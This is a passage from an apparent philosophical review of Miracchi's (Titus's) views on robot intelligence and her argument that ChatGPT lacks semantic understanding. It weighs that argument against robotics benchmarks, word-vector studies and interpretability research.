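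In the second, a six-legged robot standing on uneven ground used the current its motors drew to work out how to shift its body and share the effort between its legs. In the third, a small four-legged robot crossed evenly spaced half-cylinders, and its collisions with them turned it towards a steady heading. That heading hardly depended on how the robot had entered, and the engineers could predict it from the robot's gait, its body shape and the spacing of the half-cylinders. The robot sensed only the rotation of its legs.

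The fourth robot climbed wooded hillsides by following the slope and using a laser to avoid trees. The last two projects used more internal representation. In one, a robot recognised complicated obstacles from a catalogue it had learned, and treated each one as a round shape so that a simple controller could steer past it. In the other, a planner worked out in advance how to rearrange several objects, and the controller dealt with unexpected obstacles.

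Miracchi's framework separates what a robot does from how it does it. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with a steam engine that runs at a constant speed. An electronic sensor and a motorised valve can maintain that speed, and so can a governor, whose spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and let in less steam. The behaviour is the same either way, so it can be described without assuming anything about what the machine represents. The mathematics of stability then explains how each mechanism produces the behaviour. In the robotics paper, the description of behaviour is called an "emergent" model rather than an "agent" model because the machines may not be agents.

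The framework helped to describe these projects, but the engineers had designed them without it, and the authors chose a group whose work usually already included formal explanations. We don't yet know whether roboticists who start from the framework build better robots. The hill-climber also complicates the question about goals, because it could reach the top by following the slope, without representing the top. That supports Miracchi's view that a robot's interactions with its environment matter as much as its representations, but the engineers had still chosen the goal.

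### Brittleness in current robots

Robots have since improved by a route she did not expect. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as a new melody to play on a toy piano.

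The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra had perfect scores on playing the piano, adding numbers with an abacus, and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. The models did badly at household chores. Across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

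These results count partly against Miracchi's claim about brittleness. Systems that worked only in highly specialised and restricted circumstances should not cope with new rooms after five practice runs, especially if nobody built them mainly to control robots, yet these did very well on several tasks. The test does not refute her altogether, since a simulation is itself a controlled setting and every model failed at the chores. But performance is improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, found that the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

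Miracchi had expected real progress to come from simple robots that gradually became more capable, not from disembodied systems that excel at particular human tasks. Yet language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every controller designed for robots. Earlier tests by Anthropic support her emphasis on organisation better, because what the same model could do depended heavily on how engineers connected it to a body. Language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

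These results don't settle whether the robot understands what it is doing, because the scoring depends on where the dish or the chess piece ends up. A system could put it there whether it has the goal of doing so or only represents one. Still, Miracchi treated brittleness as a sign that formal processes were standing in for semantic ones, and robots are becoming less brittle. Her later argument about ChatGPT relies instead on whether the content of a system's states explains what it does, which better robot performance does not settle.

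### Choosing what counts as intelligent

Any such test also depends on which tasks people choose. Miracchi points out that researchers chose games such as Go because playing them well takes intelligence in humans, who have minds. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, some critics said that it was not really intelligent because it played more mechanically than people do. Miracchi sees no reason to dismiss this intuition as bias while trusting the intuitions that led researchers to choose Go as a test.

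One way round the difficulty is to distrust both and define intelligence by behaviour. Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* proposes an operational account of this kind that several sciences could share. Miracchi thinks such accounts risk leaving out part of what they set out to explain. One of her examples of an intelligent performance is realising that your ex-spouse is manipulating your children to control you, which takes reasoning about motives and often intense feeling.

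The example suggests one reason she thinks feminist and social justice concerns belong in the theory of intelligence, not only in decisions about how to use AI. If researchers define intelligence by the tasks they happen to admire, they may not count the understanding that people need in families, or under someone else's power, as intelligence. A sceptic could agree that the usual tests are too narrow but still see this as an ordinary scientific mistake that researchers could correct without any feminist premise. To answer this, Miracchi would need to show that the choice of tasks depends on values even when researchers are careful.

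## Why she denied that ChatGPT understands language

In 2020 Titus argued that AI systems were brittle because they used formal rules in place of meaning. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was far less brittle. It could write at length on almost any topic, and people began asking whether it understood what it wrote. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus argues that it probably does not, and that its successes have a simpler explanation.

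### The argument

Titus's target is a class she calls *statistics-of-occurrence models*, which developers either design to represent statistics about where words or images occur, or optimise to predict from them. It includes ChatGPT, its predecessor GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. According to the *Semantic Hypothesis*, these models have some form of semantic understanding, or the grounds of it. According to the *Statistical Hypothesis*, they track only statistics of occurrence, which correlate with meaning because people use language meaningfully. She defends the second with an argument that has five premises:

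1. A system has semantic understanding only if the semantic content of its states causally explains what it does. This is the *Functioning Criterion*.
2. Behaviour that looks meaningful does not show that a system meets the criterion, because different inner workings can produce the same behaviour.
3. Where words occur correlates closely with what they mean, so a model sensitive only to where words occur would also produce text that looks meaningful.
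4. If the simpler explanation is enough, we should prefer it until there is evidence for the other.
5. Neither the models' behaviour nor research on their internals provides strong evidence that they are sensitive to meaning itself.

She concludes that we should take these models to lack semantic understanding.

The Functioning Criterion is only a necessary condition, and Titus leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body. She prefers a more demanding account of sensitivity to meaning, but for this criterion she adopts a weaker one that many cognitive scientists accept. On the weaker account, a system can be sensitive to meaning even if formal properties drive everything it does, as long as the best explanation of its behaviour refers to what its states are about.

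An example from *Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the second premise. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION calculates ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent right. Someone who thinks understanding consists in performance will rank LOOK-UP higher, while someone who thinks it depends on what is inside a system will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the two views. Titus holds a version of the second, and a reader who holds the first can reject her argument at the outset.

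Her second premise doesn't commit her to doubting that other people understand. Each of us knows from our own experience that we understand, and other people resemble us in their brains and evolutionary history as well as their behaviour. We have no such first-hand knowledge of a chatbot understanding anything, and chatbots don't share our brains or evolutionary history.

The fourth premise makes her conclusion provisional. Titus claims only that the Statistical Hypothesis should be the default until better evidence appears. She says she has not shown that the models definitively lack what understanding requires.

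### Switzerland and Cambodia

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, shows how the third premise could be true. It represents each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in a space with many dimensions. One version, CBOW, learns to predict a word from its neighbours, and another, Skip-gram, learns to predict the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up close together. To complete the analogy "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...", researchers solve

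vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − x

and look for the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as x. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with "Switzerland" at (4, 3), "Swiss" at (4, 1) and "Cambodia" at (1, 3). Then x would be (1, 1), and the model would succeed if "Cambodian" were the closest word.

Titus cites results from 2013 in which CBOW correctly answered 24 per cent of semantic questions, such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to ...", and Skip-gram 55 per cent. On syntactic questions, which include the one about nationalities, CBOW scored 64 per cent and Skip-gram 59 per cent. She notes that the method may make the models look better than they are. If "Switzerland" and "Swiss" have very similar vectors, subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing, so x is very close to "Cambodia". "Cambodian" may then be chosen only because it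 is the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia".

She accepts that the vector for "Cambodia" *carries information* about the country, meaning that the two are reliably correlated. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same sense, although the tree does not use them to track its age. She denies that nationality helps explain how the model completes the analogy. "Swiss" occurs in text in much the same relation to "Switzerland" as "Cambodian" does to "Cambodia", and the arithmetic relies on that similarity. She writes that the model "solves*" the analogy, with an asterisk, to avoid assuming that it does what a person would do.

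### Whether behaviour can settle the question

Defenders of the Semantic Hypothesis can reply that some behaviour is too much like ours for statistics to explain. Titus takes her main example from the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia, who tested word vectors on the *Linda problem*. In this problem, people are told that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

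Bhatia averaged the vectors for the words in Linda's description, did the same for each possible answer, and counted the closest answer as the model's choice. The model made the same error as people with each of three kinds of word vector. As in people's judgements, Linda was no closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "feminist". Bhatia suggested that human judgements of this kind might rely on similar vectors.

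Titus has a simpler explanation. Descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" moves the average closer to the description. The model doesn't have to represent what a feminist is. This explanation is convincing for averaged word vectors, which record little more than such associations.

Her explanation of how GPT-3 summarises articles is more speculative. She suggests it could use cues such as repeated terms, opening sentences and phrases like "I will argue that". She adds that many of the summaries were poor. When she asked ChatGPT to summarise a draft of her paper, it called her subject "Statistical Outcome Models", a term she had never used. Such mistakes fit her hypothesis, but her argument doesn't depend on them, and they matter less as models improve.

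Some recent experiments try to separate the two explanations. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave five model set-ups instructions for invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in ordinary text. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a label for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. In one test, the researchers put the same list of rare letter pairs in two prompts. In one prompt they asked for an ordinary English story. In the other they described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language.

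The rare pairs typically made up about 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories, compared with 57 per cent in its stories in the new language. Two other models showed similarly large differences. If these models had simply repeated what they had just read, both prompts would have had the same effect. Llama, tested as a base model without training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference, but it showed signs of following the rules in some other tasks.

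Titus could reply that this too is a pattern in text, since people who state a rule often go on to follow it. But the rule was new, so a model could use that pattern only if its response depended on what the instructions asked for. If the Statistical Hypothesis covers patterns that abstract, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that almost anything is pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. They claim to have evidence of abstraction that depends on meaning, but they do not claim that the models understand as people do, and they do not identify the mechanism.

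### Whether meaning is a pattern of words

Another defence denies that meaning is separate from patterns of use. According to the *distributional hypothesis* in linguistics, words that occur in similar positions tend to have similar meanings. On a stronger reading, having a meaning is the same as having a certain pattern of use in text, so a model that tracks the pattern also tracks the meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends a related view, that language consists of relations among its elements and that "grounded meaning" is a requirement that comes from critics' theories.

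Against the stronger reading, Titus makes the common objection that a word for Cambodia must have some relation to the country, which statistics about text do not guarantee. She also argues that the defence would misdescribe how people think. When people judge that Linda is a typical feminist, they are thinking about what feminists are like. Someone who notices that tables and chairs go together has to recognise tables and chairs, not just the words. If tracking text were enough for understanding, an account of understanding would leave out this sensitivity to the world, and the claim that machines understand would become much less interesting.

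This second objection is weaker against someone who thinks that understanding has several parts. People might have both the relations between words and the relations from words to things, while language models have only the first. Søgaard (2025) calls the first *inferential semantics* and the second *referential semantics*. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, he names Titus among those who deny that models have semantic understanding, and suggests that such critics really mean that models have only inferential semantics.

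His reading is charitable, but he grants more than Titus does. On his account, a large database of concepts and their relations could already count as having the model of the world that inferential semantics needs. Titus would ask whether content explains how the system uses that database.

Søgaard argues that models have both kinds of semantics. Part of his evidence is that researchers can match words across languages without a dictionary, because the vectors for different languages form similar shapes. For example, the French words for Switzerland and Swiss might stand in nearly the same relation as the English ones. He argues that this matching would be impossible if the models had learned only relations within each language.

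However, the Statistical Hypothesis predicts the same result. French and English speakers write about the same countries, so their texts should contain similar patterns. The match shows that text contains a lot of information about the world, which Titus never denied. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a view close to hers, calling the learned patterns "shadows of meaningful human language use".

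### Meaningful sentences without a speaker who understands

Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether the chatbot understands them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the sentences have no literal meaning, because such meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Stone and Stojnić (2026) agree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that chatbots probably lack intentions to communicate, but think that sentences can have meanings without such intentions.

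Stone and Stojnić's evidence comes partly from slips of the tongue. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the cat family might say "rats" instead. The sentence "Rats belong to the cat family" is false, so it must have a meaning, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". Stone and Stojnić argue that a word gets its meaning from linguistic convention and from a causal history connecting its uses, and that chatbots inherit both through their training text. We also have to give a chatbot's output its ordinary meaning to criticise it. If a chatbot says it has read an essay it never opened, we can call the statement false only because its words have their ordinary meaning.

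Stone and Stojnić list Titus among those who deny that chatbot output is meaningful. She does say that the models do not function to produce meaningful text, but her main argument is about whether the system understands language, and it does not rely on a requirement for communicative intentions. "Cambodians come from Cambodia" could therefore be a true English sentence when ChatGPT produces it, even if nothing in ChatGPT understands it. Stone and Stojnić explicitly set aside the question of whether the chatbot itself means what its sentences mean.

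### Looking inside the models

The third defence, which Titus considers the most interesting, is that the best way to predict text may be to become sensitive to what it is about, in which case training for prediction would produce sensitivity to meaning. To test this, researchers have to look at how a model works.

One method is *causal abstraction analysis*. Researchers propose a simple causal model of how a network works, look for states in the network that correspond to the model's variables, and change those states to see whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and again on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the state that seems to hold 4 + 5 into the first run. If they are right, the first run should now give 9 + 3, or 12.

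Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this method in 2021 to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They found a causal structure that partly explained how BERT judged relations between sentences. Titus thinks the approach is promising but has two doubts about the study. First, because statistics of word occurrence correlate so closely with meaning, the researchers would have to show that their causal model explains BERT better than one whose variables are purely statistical. Second, they had given BERT extra training on hand-labelled sentences to make it detect the structure they later found, so the result does not show that prediction alone would produce it.

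Research on later models partly answers the second doubt. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how researchers at Anthropic found a *feature*, a direction in the space of a model's internal states, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. The model had not been trained to have this feature using labelled examples. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

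Like Titus, Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation with the bridge is not enough for a feature to represent it. They take their criteria from two other writers on representation in language models, Yetman and Williams, who argue that a feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and its role explains why the system succeeds. The experiment shows that this feature has effects, but a control that only made bridge-related words more likely might have had the same effects. A more revealing test would replace a model's state for Cambodia with its state for Switzerland and ask about the capital, the currency and the neighbouring countries. If all the answers changed as the facts require, even where the surrounding words favoured the old answers, a description in terms of content would explain more than one in terms of nearby words. On the weaker account that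 Titus adopts, that would be strong evidence that the model meets the Functioning Criterion.

Her appeal to simplicity is also less secure than it was. Any good predictor of text reflects the statistics of text, but it could do so in different ways. Beckmann and Queloz point to *grokking*, in which a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly gets new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls as this happens, so explaining everything by a mass of separate word associations may be the more complicated hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz also report evidence that models still rely on memorised fragments and shallow cues, so a model might be sensitive to content in one task and not in another.

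The bridge feature's response to pictures does not by itself answer Titus. She had considered image models and found one point in their favour. A picture of a dollar bill can share the bill's square corners, while the words "dollar bill" cannot. But most photographs show the bill at an angle, and no image has the property of being a cat. She thinks captioned pictures mainly add more correlations. She also cites a test in which the image generator DALL-E 2 failed ten times to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster. Yet our eyes also receive slanted images of dollar bills, and we still see the bills as rectangular. Since having only images to work from does not prevent understanding, her argument has to rely on what a system does with them.

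Even clear evidence of an internal model of the world might not settle whether ChatGPT understands language. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether such models capture human-level understanding. The Functioning Criterion is also only one requirement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided. But research on model internals now provides some evidence of the kind Titus asked for against her fifth premise.

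### Training on answers that can be checked

Titus also asks whether ChatGPT's later training, on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers, could have made it sensitive to meaning. She looks at InstructGPT, a similar model whose trainers preferred truthful answers. Its truthfulness score was about double GPT-3's, but nearly all the gain came from replacing wrong answers with uninformative ones such as "I have no comment". She also quotes OpenAI's 2022 remark that there was "currently no source of truth" during this kind of training.

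That remark does not apply to an important way developers now train models. They give a model mathematics or programming problems, have a computer check its answers, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. The computer checks whether an answer is correct, not whether a person likes it or would probably have written it.

Whether such a model still fits Titus's definition depends on which part of its training one considers. It first learned to predict text, so she could count it, as she did ChatGPT, as a statistics-of-occurrence model with further training. But its developers also optimised it for something other than prediction, and her argument that prediction alone is unlikely to produce sensitivity to meaning does not cover that. Either way, whether a model meets the Functioning Criterion can't depend on the label, because two models with exactly the same internal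 numbers would function in the same way, however each had been trained.

Access to a source of truth does not guarantee that a program is sensitive to meaning either. A program can mark "Cambodian" correct by comparing it, letter by letter, with an answer key. It need not know anything about Cambodia, although the person who wrote the key did. Similarly, a proof checker uses formal rules to test whether each line follows from earlier ones.

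When an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians had long failed to settle, and a proof checker accepts every line, the proof is much harder to attribute to familiar word patterns than the Cambodia analogy is. Titus would still ask how the system produced it, because one cannot tell from a correct proof whether the content of the system's states guided the work. The system might have generated a huge number of attempts and kept one that passed. That would explain how it discarded the failures, but not how it came up with an attempt good enough to pass.

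Mathematics is also an unusual test, because valid formal steps preserve truth whether or not anyone understands them. Success at such steps might be little evidence of understanding on the more demanding account that Titus prefers. But a system would meet the weaker criterion she adopts in the paper if its internal steps reliably followed the mathematical relations between the things they represent. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change the system's internal states while it was constructing a proof and see how its reasoning was affected.
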